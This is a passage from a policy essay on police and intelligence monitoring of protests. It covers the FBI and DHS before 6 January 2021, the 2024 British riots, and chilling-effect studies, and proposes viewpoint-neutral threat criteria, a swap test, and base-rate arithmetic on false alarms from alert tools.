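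Dataminr's representative, Amy Albanese, replied two days later that the company could not alert on the planning or scheduling of protests, only on related public safety concerns. Its agreements with social media companies and its contract with the city both imposed this limit. The lieutenant at the D.C. Metropolitan Police Department answered that this was understood, and that the police were more concerned with threats of "armed protests" and people planning to bring firearms to the city.

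The second request is much better than the first. It specifies a kind of conduct, a place and a period, and it would read the same if the marchers had supported Joe Biden. But a similar search in a state where people may carry guns openly would pick up lawful rallies, which is a problem with the wording of threat criteria. The emails don't show whether Dataminr set up the search or what it found.

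A contract term seems to have helped narrow the request. But Dataminr's staff had kept a schedule of upcoming protests earlier that year, and by 2023 the company was alerting the Los Angeles police to some protests before they began. A buyer who wants such a limit should check the alerts it receives as well as the contract.

### What agencies had seen before 6 January

The Senate report, by the staff of the committee's Democratic majority, concludes that the agencies' failures before the attack "were not failures to obtain intelligence". The FBI and DHS had plenty of warnings and did too little with them.

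On 3 January, the FBI's Washington office circulated an internal email summarising what it knew. The email listed a plan by Proud Boys members to set up an "armed encampment" on the National Mall, a post telling readers to bring food and guns, and a TikTok video of someone holding a gun and saying "storm the Capitol on January 6th". In the same email, the office said it had no information to suggest anything other than protected activity. At 10am on 6 January, the FBI noted people in the crowd with ballistic helmets, body armour and radio equipment, and still reported "no credible threats at this time".

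The Senate committee found that the FBI had considered each threat separately and dismissed it. Jennifer Moore, who ran intelligence at the Washington office, later described the posts as "some rhetoric" about how people should storm the Capitol, which to her was different from saying they were going to. This is a reasonable judgement on any one post, since most people who write such things stay at home.

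It works less well for hundreds of posts about the same building on the same day. Suppose that each vague threat has only a 1% chance of being sincere, and that an agency has seen 200 of them. If they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one is sincere is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. (These figures are invented, and real posts are not independent, because people copy each other.) The same arithmetic would make almost any large protest movement look dangerous, because a big enough crowd always includes some people who talk about violence. So the total can't justify treating the marchers as suspects. At most it justifies preparing for trouble.

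Donell Harvin, who headed Washington's fusion centre, told investigators that officers need a specific, credible threat before they knock on someone's door, but that a "vast amount" of vague threats should have prompted stronger defences at the Capitol. Extra officers and barriers at a building do almost no harm to an innocent marcher, whereas a visit from the FBI can do a good deal. An agency can therefore act on weaker evidence to protect a place than to investigate a person.

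The FBI could have reviewed the tips about 6 January 2021 together, because on 27 December it had created a tag, CERTUNREST, that let staff see all the logged ones at once. But its Counterterrorism Division didn't log Parler tips that it considered not credible, although FBI policy required it to log tips regardless of credibility.

Officials also expected a repeat of the earlier fights. Richard Donoghue, then a senior Justice Department official, recalled "relief" that few counter-protesters were likely to come. The Capitol Police had written on 3 January that "Congress itself is the target", and Moore later accepted that this assessment had been right and the FBI's wrong. This exposes a weakness in the argument for monitoring clashes, because analysts watching for one kind of violence can explain away signs of another.

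### How over-collection led to a miss

DHS's mistakes during the 2020 Portland protests contributed to its mistakes in January 2021. After criticism of its work in 2020, which included reports on journalists, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis became much more cautious. Its analysts told their inspector general about a "pendulum swing" from thinking almost anything was reportable during the Portland protests to being afraid to report anything by January.

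The office's guidance allowed analysts to report a post for three reasons: it contained a true threat or incitement, it improved understanding of a known threat actor, or it showed a risk of violence at a time of heightened threat. A senior official confirmed that analysts had been trained to use only the first. Of the 21 analysts who collected public posts, 16 had less than a year's experience. On 2 January some of the analysts messaged each other that it felt as though people were "actually going to try and hurt politicians", but they issued no warning. At 2:58pm on 6 January, with rioters already inside the Capitol, someone at the office wrote in an internal email that it had taken the chatter for hyperbole "and as such protected speech".

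The law on protected speech limits whom the state can punish. It doesn't stop an analyst from telling the Capitol Police that many people are talking about their building, and withholding that information because the speech is protected is a mistake. According to the Senate report, the FBI made a similar mistake when it used its standard for investigating a tip to decide whether to share it.

There is usually a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, but within six months DHS had too many false alarms and then a disastrous miss. An agency that monitors too broadly may eventually face a scandal, and analysts frightened by a scandal are not good at spotting threats.

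### Would more collection have helped?

The best evidence that a tool mattered comes from the FBI's badly timed switch from Dataminr to ZeroFox. Dataminr's contract ended on 31 December 2020 and ZeroFox took over the next day, but ZeroFox's automated searches weren't ready. The Washington office warned on 3 January that its social media abilities "might be slightly degraded". Moore later said the change "absolutely" affected how the office looked at social media, because more analysts had to search by hand.

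It is harder to show that the FBI missed anything important as a result. The inspector general's review, which drew on more than 200 witnesses and 500,000 documents, found no potentially critical intelligence that the FBI had and other law enforcement agencies lacked. Several agencies already knew about the forum where users were sharing maps of the Capitol's tunnels. When the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, circulated a report with such a map on the night of 5 January, a Capitol Police officer passed the images to a colleague, remarking that they "keep coming up". The Capitol Police put more officers at the tunnels.

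The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General still faulted the FBI for not asking its field offices what their informants knew, which the bureau's deputy director called a "basic step that was missed". Twenty-six informants were in Washington for the day's events, and field offices had told the Washington office or headquarters about only five of them. The inspector general could not say what asking the field offices would have turned up. Informants' earlier reports were no more specific than the information the FBI had from tips and social media.

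The inspector general thought that the FBI had prepared well for its supporting role, and the Senate staff thought that it had badly underestimated the threat, but they were mostly answering different questions. The inspector general asked whether other agencies had the facts, and largely found that they did. The Senate staff asked whether anyone had told those agencies what the facts amounted to, and found that the FBI and DHS had not. The inspector general's finding is harder to reconcile with *Capitol Attack* (2023), a review of ten federal agencies by GAO, the audit office of Congress. All ten had identified potential threats of violence, but GAO found that some had not fully processed or shared them, so critical information did not reach key agencies.

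None of this suggests that the agencies needed to collect much more about the marchers. Asking informants might have helped, and so would a working search tool, but it would have helped more if someone had combined the warnings the agencies already had and sent the Capitol Police a one-page summary.

That page was harder to write than it looks in hindsight. HSToday's *Federal Agencies Identified Some Threats but Failed to Fully Process and Share* reports that most agencies had used the same methods for the racial-justice demonstrations that summer. Those events also attracted violent talk. To know whether a lower threshold would have been wise, an agency would have to count the rallies that drew similar posts but stayed peaceful.

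### The British riots of 2024

Evidence from Britain better supports collecting more intelligence. On 29 July 2024 a knife attacker murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and riots followed in many towns and cities. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published two reports on the police response. The first found that police had failed to see the significance of a series of precursor events and had gaps in intelligence linked to social media and the dark web, according to Nation.Cymru's *Southport riots review finds police underestimated risk of disorder* (2024).

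The second, from May 2025, drew on more than 210 interviews. Police had graded the national threat of disorder as "low" in both 2023 and 2024. The inspectors considered this grading wrong, and it affected how quickly forces mobilised. *Norfolk’s Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC) response to inspections* (2025) summarises the findings and adds that many forces had little capability to deal with online content. Part of the British failure was also in how intelligence was handled. Several separate teams dealt with intelligence on disorder, each with its own priorities and terminology, and inspectors couldn't tell which part of the network was responsible for it.

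Monitoring protest organisers would probably not have helped police much. HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* reports no conclusive evidence that any specific group had planned and coordinated the riots. Most of the incitement came from disaffected individuals, influencers or groups, and had little to do with their ideology or political views. A force with a detailed file on every campaign group in Merseyside could have missed nearly all of it. Police lacked a fast way to find incitement and false rumours in the hours after a shocking event, and to answer the rumours with facts.

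Inspectors also criticised the police for failing to learn from earlier outbreaks of disorder, including how to react to changing public sentiment. This advice is riskier because a force could follow it by tracking who is angry about immigration, a lawful opinion held by millions of people who took no part in the violence. A force could also follow it by having neighbourhood officers talk to residents, as the chief inspector recommended in the same statement. Police Professional's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* reports the National Police Chiefs' Council's objection that police "cannot and should not regulate social media", but police can look for threats without regulating a platform.

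### Do agencies know that monitoring works?

Agencies mostly don't know whether monitoring assemblies produces useful information, because they haven't measured it. The Brennan Center, which opposes much of this monitoring, has collected several official reviews. The closest to the question of protests is from 2021, when DHS lawyers examined the work of staff who searched public sources for emerging threats. The lawyers found that the staff gathered material on "a broad range of general threats" that ultimately yielded "information of limited value".

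Intelligence officials concluded that collecting the social media names of visa applicants added "no value" to screening, and an inspector general found in 2017 that DHS had not measured whether its pilot schemes for vetting visa applicants and refugees worked. These findings show that agencies have run large programmes for years without checking whether they work. They don't show that monitoring protests is useless, because looking for a terrorist among visa applicants is a different task from looking for a planned attack on a march.

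The safeguards are also largely untested. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff described in detail the FBI's rules for searching public information, but said several were too new to judge how well they worked. The FBI also withheld certain information about three of its tools, including ZeroFox, from the public version of their report.

### Does monitoring keep people away?

The other main argument against monitoring is the chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activity because they think the state is watching. The best-known evidence is about what people read, not whether they attend assemblies. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney chose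 the subjects from a list of keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method of measurement. Because they fell suddenly when the news broke, surveillance is a plausible cause, but Penney could not ask readers why they had stayed away.

In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether reminding people that the government monitors online activity makes them less willing to speak. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about US air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Some of them had read the reminder first. It mainly affected people who thought surveillance was justified, who became less willing to speak when they believed that others disagreed with them.

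Neither result can be used to estimate how many people stay away from a march. Marchers expect to be seen and have friends with them, unlike someone who looks up "car bomb" alone at night and expects privacy. People already committed to a cause may not care about being watched, or may turn out in greater numbers because it angers them. Both studies also involved a national spy agency that was in the news, whereas most marchers never learn that a campus office received an alert about them.

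On the other hand, clicking on an article carries almost no risk, and people still avoided it. A foreign student who could lose a visa, or an airman who has read that a rally might jeopardise military service, has much more to lose. Kirk Wolff's account of fellow students who were afraid to join the sit-in at the University of Virginia fits this pattern, though it is only one account. The studies make it reasonable to expect some chilling effect, probably concentrated among the less committed and the more vulnerable, but they don't establish how large it is.

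### Questions to answer in writing

FBI rules require an authorised purpose that is "well-founded and well-documented", and forbid investigations whose sole purpose is to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. A police force, base or university can ask the same of itself by answering these questions before anyone switches a tool on:

- What decision will the information change, and who will make it? "Situational awareness" is not a decision.
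- Could the organiser, the permit office or a neighbourhood officer tell us the same thing?
- Which of the four choices are we making, and why wouldn't a narrower one do?
- If we are searching for threats, what specific sign of violence do we have, and would we search on the same evidence if the rally were for the opposite cause?
- How many alerts do we expect each day, and who has time to read them and the posts behind them?
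- Who will look at all the vague threats together, and what can that person order without investigating anyone?
- Who else will receive what we find, and will they be able to tell a traffic notice from a threat warning?
- On what date will the search stop and the posts be deleted, and where will we keep the search terms and the reason for them?
- What result would persuade us not to do this at the next rally?

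## Writing threat criteria that do not depend on viewpoint

Before the software runs, someone has to write down which facts turn a post about a rally into a threat. Otherwise the agency will be using the vendor's definition, or whatever the analyst on duty finds alarming. The Washington police asked for threats of "armed protests", which is close to a usable criterion but also fits a lawful gun-rights rally.

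### Rules that already require a link to crime

Several American rules allow police to collect political information only when they have some evidence of a crime, though the rules differ in how much evidence they require. The federal regulation 28 CFR Part 23 covers criminal intelligence systems funded by certain federal crime-control grants. According to NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*, an agency may keep information about a person only if it reasonably suspects that person of involvement in crime. It may not keep information about anyone's political, religious or social views unless the information "directly relates" to criminal conduct and the agency reasonably suspects the person or group concerned.

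Reasonable suspicion here means enough facts for a trained officer to see a reasonable possibility that someone is involved in "a definable criminal activity or enterprise". The word "definable" is useful because it requires an analyst to name a crime, such as arson, rather than cite "unrest". The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *28 CFR Part 23 Overview* (2015) also warns against automatically entering the names of an organisation's members without first determining that the organisation is a criminal enterprise or a front for one.

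An agency may keep a record for at most five years without reviewing it. A reviewer who decides to retain it must note their name, the date and the reason. Agencies must also destroy misleading or obsolete information and tell recipients about corrections. Five years is defensible for a file on a suspected arsonist, but a post about a peaceful march should never enter the system.

The regulation has a large gap because it governs only intelligence systems. A Dataminr email about a rally probably falls outside it if nobody files the email in such a system. The regulation doesn't prevent warnings, since it allows an agency to share an assessment with any official or other person when that is necessary to avoid imminent danger to life or property.

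New York set a lower standard of evidence. Since 1985, the Handschu court settlement has governed how the city's police investigate political activity. According to the NYPD's *Current and Proposed Modifications of Handschu Guidelines Required by Settlement* (2016), police need "articulable and factual" information about possible unlawful activity for a preliminary inquiry, but they need not have verified it. The preamble to the NYPD's *Guidelines for Investigations Involving Political Activity* justifies the low standard by arguing that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, police had to investigate potential terrorism before anyone broke the law.

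A low threshold makes it more important for someone outside the investigation to check the reasons. The 2016 proposals, which followed revelations that the police had spied on Muslims, barred investigations motivated by race, religion or ethnicity. Judge Charles Haight rejected the first version that October, according to the National Lawyers Guild's *Judge Approves Enhanced Surveillance Rules Following Disclosure of NYPD Muslim Surveillance Program*. He thought it provided too little oversight of a department with a "systemic inclination" to ignore the rules. An outsider, the Civilian Representative, now serves on the NYPD's Handschu Committee, which deals with requests to open, extend or close certain political investigations, according to the *Seventh Annual Report of the Civilian Representative* (2026).

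The D.C. Code's *First Amendment Rights and Police Standards* has the clearest definition of reasonable suspicion, which excludes suspicion based on race, religion or "lawful political affiliation or activity". To investigate people's political activity, police need reasonable suspicion that those people are planning or committing a crime, and the political activity must be relevant to that crime. A commander must approve the investigation in writing for up to 120 days at a time. If the evidence is weaker but still needs checking, a commander can approve a preliminary inquiry for 60 days.

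The same law lets police gather public information about future assemblies without approval. They may also talk openly with organisers about numbers and plans, and study past assemblies to decide how many officers to send. But they may not film a march to identify participants who are doing nothing unlawful. The law therefore separates planning for an assembly from treating its participants as suspects, a distinction many alert feeds do not make.

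It is hard to know how well the law works. The D.C. Auditor (2017) found that the police department's policies complied with it. But the police reported conducting no investigations of this kind, so the auditor could not test whether they followed the policies. Officers may have shown restraint, or they may not have counted what they did as an "investigation". The second possibility matters for automated tools because software can scan posts without anyone opening a case.

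The Pentagon directive that the TALON office broke barred collecting information on people solely because they opposed government policy. The word "solely" weakened the rule, since an analyst can nearly always find a second reason. The directive also generally required personnel to get approval from the Secretary of Defense or a designee before attending a civilian demonstration to gather information. That requirement dates from 1980 and does not mention analysts who follow a demonstration online.

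### A specification for the tool and the analyst

A tool needs something more concrete than "reasonable suspicion". A threat alert should have a field for each of these:

1. Intent: words or actions that suggest someone means to use violence or commit a serious crime, or is urging others to.
2. Target: a person, a building or an identifiable group.
3. Means: a weapon, materials or some other ability to do it.
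4. Time or place.
5. Reason to believe it: for example, evidence of preparation, an earlier attack by the same person, or a thread that rules out a joke.

An analyst should send a threat alert only after recording the intent, the target, a reason to believe the threat, and at least one of the other two criteria. If all five were required, analysts could miss real threats, because people who plan attacks don't always announce their weapons. The Homeland Security analysts who used only the strictest of their reporting criteria before 6 January 2021 issued no warning.

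The criteria should list the offenses that count as "serious crime", or the term will expand to cover minor ones. The list should include killing, kidnapping, assault, arson, the use of explosives and major destruction of property. It should leave out trespass, blocking a road and marching without a permit, which police can handle on the day without calling the march a threat.

The following may never justify a threat alert alone:

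- the cause, or anyone's position on it
- a party or candidate
- religion, or hostility to religion
- membership of a group, donations to it or online links with its members
- criticism of officials, police or companies, however rude
- organising or attending an assembly
- lawful disruption, such as a boycott, a strike, chanting or a very large crowd

Matching several items on this list is not evidence of a crime, either. For example, a devout member of an unpopular group who goes to every march and insults the mayor matches four of them.

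A rule against relying on viewpoint alone is more workable than a rule against considering it at all. For example, if a man threatens to burn down a clinic without naming it, his views on abortion may help police work out which clinic he means. 28 CFR Part 23 allows this use because his views then directly relate to a crime.

Each item then gets one of three labels. The time limits below are suggestions.

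| Label | When to use it | Who receives it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, no threat information | By default | Event and traffic planners | Until the event ends |
| Unclear | Someone may intend violence, but the other evidence is missing | One named reviewer | 72 hours, unless the reviewer finds more |
| Threat | The required fields are complete | Officers who can act on it | As long as the rules on criminal records allow |

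The default label matters because the tool has to assign every march to a category. If the only categories are "unrest", "potential danger" and "domestic extremism", even a perfect classifier will put a peaceful march in one of them.

An "unclear" label gives analysts an alternative to treating a vague threat as real or discarding it. One reviewer can then see all the vague threats against a building together and ask for more guards there, without opening a file on anyone. Unresolved threats could easily pile up under the label, so it needs a short time limit and a named reviewer.

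An agency that uses a large language model can have it fill in the same form. The model should quote the words that support each field and return the default label if it can't find any. This is safer than asking it to rate how dangerous a post is from 0 to 100, because a person can check a quotation in a few seconds. The organiser who promised to "shut this city down on Saturday" gave a time and a place but expressed no intent to hurt anyone, so her march would get the default label.

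### The swap test

A reviewer can test whether a criterion depends on viewpoint by replacing the cause, party or target of criticism in an example with its opposite, while keeping every act, weapon, date and place the same. Someone who hasn't seen the original then labels the new version. If the label changes, either the rule or the person applying it is treating the two sides differently.

A tester could easily check the Minot message by replacing the Dakota Patriot Rally with a dinner for a progressive youth organisation, calling the organisation "radical left", and asking whether airmen should still be warned that attending could jeopardise their careers. For Kennesaw State, where police entered details of demonstrators before a US senator's town hall, the tester would substitute conservatives protesting at a Democrat's event.

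Some acts have no exact equivalent from the opposing viewpoint. A burning cross outside a Black family's house is a threat because people who burned crosses went on to commit violence, and no other object means quite the same thing outside another family's house. The tester should therefore match the message the target would receive, even if that means using a different object.

A rule can pass the neutrality test and still be useless. The Postal Service's search for the word "protest," for example, would flag protests for every cause.

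When a criterion fails, an analyst can usually rewrite it by asking what crime its author was worried about:

| Original criterion | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Disruptive First Amendment activity" (Philadelphia fusion centre) | A credible plan to damage a named data centre or injure people there, with a method, a date or both |
| "Unusual questions or behavior" (Orange County fusion centre) | An attempt to bring an illegal weapon into the meeting, break into a locked area or follow an official home |
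| A key organiser with a very large following (ZeroFOX) | A credible call by anyone, whatever their following, to attack a named target by a stated method or at a stated time or place |

The Philadelphia phrase is especially poor because the law protects a lot of disruption, and people often protest to cause disruption. Under the replacement wording, the online talk of explosives would probably have been rated "unclear", since the analysts had no specific information about plans to attack local sites. A reviewer could then have followed it up, and complaints about electricity bills would have dropped out.

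Some criteria describe a viewpoint and no conduct. Analysts should delete these, because rewording a criterion such as "anti-capitalism" can't make it a sign of planned violence.

### Official texts accused of naming viewpoints

In January 2023, analysts at the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia, circulated an internal memo on what they called "radical-traditionalist" Catholics, many of whom prefer the Latin Mass. They believed violent white supremacists were taking an interest in this group and proposed developing sources in its churches. They relied partly on a list of hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that conservatives distrust.

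The FBI withdrew the memo in February after it leaked, saying it did not meet the bureau's standards. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the FBI's own review had found no malicious intent. The review had also found too little evidence linking the religious ideology to violent extremism, and concluded that the analysts had confused the two. The memo came from a real investigation of a man who talked online about violence and attended such a church. The FBI had good reason to investigate him, but his fellow worshippers had done nothing to justify attention from informants. This was a human error, and software does not appear to have played any part.

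The other disputed text, National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), remains in force. President Trump signed it on 25 September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and a day after a gunman attacked an immigration enforcement office in Dallas. Much of the memorandum, which the White House published as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), concerns conduct. Trump ordered investigators to prioritise crimes such as arson, assaults on federal officers and solicitation of violence, which any administration would want to stop.

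But Trump also described "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" as common threads behind the violence. In the same passage he listed "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. He told the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" common to the organisations responsible. He also included trespass among the terrorist acts to prioritise.

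That December, Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (2025) ordered federal agencies to search their files within 14 days for intelligence on Antifa. It also told the FBI to set up cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of domestic terrorist leaders. Bloomberg Law's report on the leaked memo, *Bondi Orders FBI Extremism Intelligence Review with Antifa Focus* (2025), confirms that Antifa was its main focus.

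The government's defence is that these documents target violence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes the policy as a strategy against organised political violence. Bondi's memo defines domestic terrorism as criminal conduct involving acts dangerous to human life, and a footnote forbids investigations based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. Read literally, the listed opinions describe only people who are already willing to use violence.

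That reading is fair to the text, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Even if nearly everyone who attacks an immigration officer opposes immigration enforcement, almost nobody who opposes it attacks an officer. An analyst with two weeks to search old files will find opinions much more easily than evidence of a willingness to use violence. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as in the Pentagon's directive, because it lets an opinion count towards an investigation as long as something else is present.

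Thomas Brzozowski, who was the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism for ten years, makes a similar argument in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* (2025). He calls the footnote "technically accurate" but too weak to offset the incentives created by money, tip lines and reporting deadlines. He also claims that Bondi told agencies to build lists of groups based on ideology. This is somewhat overstated, since the memo asks for a list of groups "engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism". FIRE, a free-speech organisation, accepts that this limit narrows the list, but points out that officials still decide how to apply it.

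Brzozowski uses a version of the swap test, arguing that a later administration could replace Antifa with "Christian nationalist networks" and use the same lists, rewards and grants. The Richmond memo and NSPM-7 are already close to such a swap, since the memo treated a form of Christian devotion as a lead and NSPM-7 treats hostility to Christianity as one. FIRE draws a comparison with the tax officials who gave extra scrutiny to applications from groups with "Tea Party" or "Patriots" in their names. The officials called this a shortcut, and it mainly affected conservatives.

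Court records from Minnesota give some idea of how agencies have applied the policy. In August 2026 FIRE, the Society for the Rule of Law and Democracy, and the Cato Institute supported defendants who wanted the government to hand over more evidence about an investigation of protests against immigration enforcement. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) states that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened the investigation under NSPM-7. Undercover agents went to meetings in churches, libraries and schools and monitored encrypted chats. In December 2025 they attended a training session whose leaders urged people to observe immigration officers nonviolently and obey the officers' commands. The agents' report recorded no unlawful activity.

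The brief is one-sided, since the groups chose records that help the defendants. DHS said its financial inquiry was meant to find out who was funding campaigns that supported violence and the destruction of property, which is a legitimate purpose. Some of the criminal charges prosecutors have brought may also be sound. Even so, agents who had just watched a trainer tell people to obey the law should have recorded that the assembly produced no threat information. The brief instead describes long notes on groups' slogans and political philosophies. It names no threat-assessment software, so the evidence points to the policy and the agents who carried it out.

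Jindia and Benavidez (2026) acknowledge in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, that NSPM-7 gave agencies no new legal powers. They report that the Justice Department and the White House have since issued documents expanding the policy, and that in 2026 the government added "anti-technology extremists" to its list of threats, a label it applied to opponents of data centres. Melinda Haas reports on Techdirt that representatives of more than 65 countries came to Washington in July for a government meeting on left-wing terrorism.

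### Does ideology predict violence?

The main objection to viewpoint-neutral criteria is that some ideologies produce more violence than others, so a tool that ignores ideology discards useful information. The premise is partly true. Jindia and Benavidez cite FBI and DHS reports that found white supremacists had been the deadliest source of domestic terrorism since 2017. NSPM-7 cites different attacks, including Kirk's murder, as evidence of a campaign by the left. Both lists contain real killings, and each would justify a filter aimed at a different side's supporters.

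An agency can learn very little about any one person from differences between groups. In an invented example, 10 million people hold some view and 20 of them attack someone in a year, while 18 of the 90 million people who don't hold it do the same. The rates are 2 per million and 0.2 per million, so people who hold the view are ten times as likely to attack someone. A tool that flagged everyone with the view would still be wrong about 9,999,980 people and would miss 18 of the 38 attackers.

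Conduct narrows the search far more than viewpoint does. If 1 in 50 people who post a threat with a target and a date mean it, that rate is 10,000 times the rate among people who merely hold the view.

Police should follow up a threat with a target and a date, whatever the views of the person who posted it. Considering those views as well might help them decide which threat to look into first, though it wouldn't change whether they look into it. If the view still multiplied the odds by ten among people who had posted such a threat, the odds would rise from 1:49 to 10:49, or from a probability of 2% to about 17%, and either risk justifies a follow-up. The increase would probably be smaller, because people who make specific threats already differ from everyone else who shares their opinions.

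Ideology is also a poor guide to violence that has no clear politics. Brzozowski points to FBI testimony about a sharp rise in "nihilistic violent extremism", and mentions one such extremist's plot to kill the president. A filter for political slogans could miss someone like that. After the British riots of 2024, inspectors similarly found that most of the incitement had little to do with the inciters' political views.

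Information about groups is more useful for planning. A national agency can reasonably assign more analysts to a movement whose members have carried out more attacks, and a city can send more officers to a march if the same organisers' last two marches ended in stabbings. Both decisions depend on what people did, so they pass the swap test, but neither justifies opening a file on someone who has just joined.

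### One list, two rallies

The specification should give matching results for events on opposite political sides. Two hypothetical examples are a gun-rights rally at a state capitol where people may carry rifles openly and a march against deportations outside an immigration office.

| Evidence | Gun-rights rally | March against deportations | Label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | "Bring your rifle. We will not comply." | "Mask up. We're shutting them down." | Assembly, no threat information |
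| Hostile post | "The governor has it coming." | "Those agents have it coming." | Unclear |
| Specific post | A man posts the governor's route and a photo of a pistol, and says he will shoot at 1pm | A man posts the agents' route and a photo of petrol bombs, and says he will throw them at 1pm | Threat |

In the last row, police should look for the man and protect his target. The other people at the rally keep the default label.

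A neutral rule can still fall more heavily on one movement, partly because movements have different habits. Hundreds of people at the gun-rights rally have weapons, so a careless analyst could fill in the "means" field for all of them, and any boast would then look like a plan. The specification should count a lawful weapon as means only when its owner connects it with a target. Masks cause a similar problem at the other event, because they worry police but are not evidence of a plan.

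Movements also use different figures of speech. Some religious conservatives describe politics as spiritual warfare, and some anarchists talk about burning everything down, but mostly neither group means it literally. A tool tested mainly on one side's figures of speech will misclassify the other's. The choice of platform affects the results too. An agency that monitored only Parler in 2021 would have found mostly right-wing threats, however fair its criteria were.

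The hardest cause of viewpoint bias to remove is the choice of crimes. A neutrally worded criterion such as "plans to obstruct federal officers" will mostly flag people on the left during a dispute over deportations, but it would have flagged people on the right in 2014, when armed supporters of a Nevada rancher confronted federal land officials. NSPM-7 prioritizes doxing, which is publishing people's private details to encourage harassment, and uses immigration agents as its example. Another administration could prioritize blocking the entrances of abortion clinics. Both are real offences, and officials could defend either choice without mentioning an opinion. An agency can limit this bias by choosing crimes according to the harm they do and applying the list to every kind of victim, so that publishing a clinic doctor's home address to encourage an attack counts the same as publishing an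 immigration officer's.

A fair rule can produce unequal numbers of alerts. If supporters of one cause make a larger number of specific threats in a given month, the rule should flag them more often that month. An agency has to count its errors on each side to tell whether the difference comes from real threats or partisan skew.

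## Measuring false alarms when violence is rare

A tool that is 95% accurate can still be wrong in most of its alerts about protests. Suppose it examines 10,000 assemblies, 1% of which turn violent, and flags 90% of the violent ones and 5% of the peaceful ones. These figures are invented and somewhat favorable to the tool. It would flag 90 violent assemblies and 495 peaceful ones, so about 85% of its alerts would be false.

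| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Peaceful | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, a precision of about 15%. The tool still classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 events correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

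The false alarms win because peaceful events outnumber violent ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a small one. In general,

Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is the share of violent events that the tool flags, and f is the share of peaceful events that it flags.

A flagged event is about 15 times as likely as the average event to turn violent, while an unflagged one has only a 0.1% chance. An event planner could use the alerts to decide which organisers to ring first. But an officer who treats every flagged event as dangerous will be wrong more than five times out of six.

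Searching posts is even harder because real threats are much rarer among them. If a million posts contain ten real threats, and the tool catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the agency gets nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. This helps explain why some school officials thought close to 99% of Social Sentinel's alerts were false.

A language model that recognises jokes might cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The agency would then receive about 100 false alerts along with its nine correct ones. Precision would be about 8%, meaning that about 11 in 12 alerts would still be wrong. Catching the tenth threat as well would raise precision only to 9%.

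### How often US protests turn violent

Two projects supply most of the data for a realistic base rate. The Crowd Counting Consortium, run by the University of Connecticut and the Harvard Kennedy School, has counted US protests since 2017. Phillips (2026) explains in *New Data Shows Number of Pro-Immigration Rallies Has Escalated* that a program searches news sites every day, and researchers sort the results and add events from social media and the public. The other project, ACLED, records political violence and demonstrations around the world.

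Even in 2020, when some of the protests over George Floyd's murder became riots, most events caused no reported damage. The Ash Center's *Crowd Counting Consortium*, an early analysis from Harvard, covers nearly 12,000 anti-racism events, more than 96% of them without reported property damage. Protesters were injured at 2.4% of the events and police at 1.4%. The share without damage hardly changed as the count continued. The Christian Science Monitor's *BLM and Floyd protests were largely peaceful, data confirms* puts it at 96.7% for May 2020 to June 2021. The damage figures don't measure severity, so an event with one broken window counts the same as one with a night of looting.

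ACLED's figure for that summer was a little lower. It classed more than 93% of about 7,750 Black Lives Matter demonstrations as peaceful, as Mansoor (2020) reported in *93% of Black Lives Matter Protests Have Been Peaceful*. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since most of the events with damage happened in May and June 2020.

Protests were more peaceful in 2025. The consortium's researchers counted 4,770 anti-Trump protests that April and May for Waging Nonviolence's *American Spring?* (2025). Police were injured at three of them, and participants were injured or property was damaged at two, so at most about 0.1% involved injuries or property damage. The count ended just before the June protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, so it may make the movement look more peaceful than it was. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) for January reports that roughly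 97% of demonstrations in the whole of 2025 involved no violence or police intervention. The other 3% includes peaceful protests where police made arrests, so the violent share must have been smaller.

On 28 March 2026, opponents of Trump held more than 2,400 "No Kings" demonstrations. According to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) for April, over 99% were peaceful, and violent incidents occurred in at least two places, Los Angeles and Portland.

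Base rates can change quickly. In January 2026 immigration officers killed two people in Minnesota during a large deportation operation. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) for February reports physical confrontations at up to 30% of demonstrations in the first half of that month, more than ten times the average for pro-immigration protests since Trump's return to office. That figure includes arrests and forceful dispersals, so it is not a rate of violence by protesters. But an agency that had set up its tool using the lower figures from the previous spring would have badly underestimated the chance of a confrontation.

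### How the two projects count

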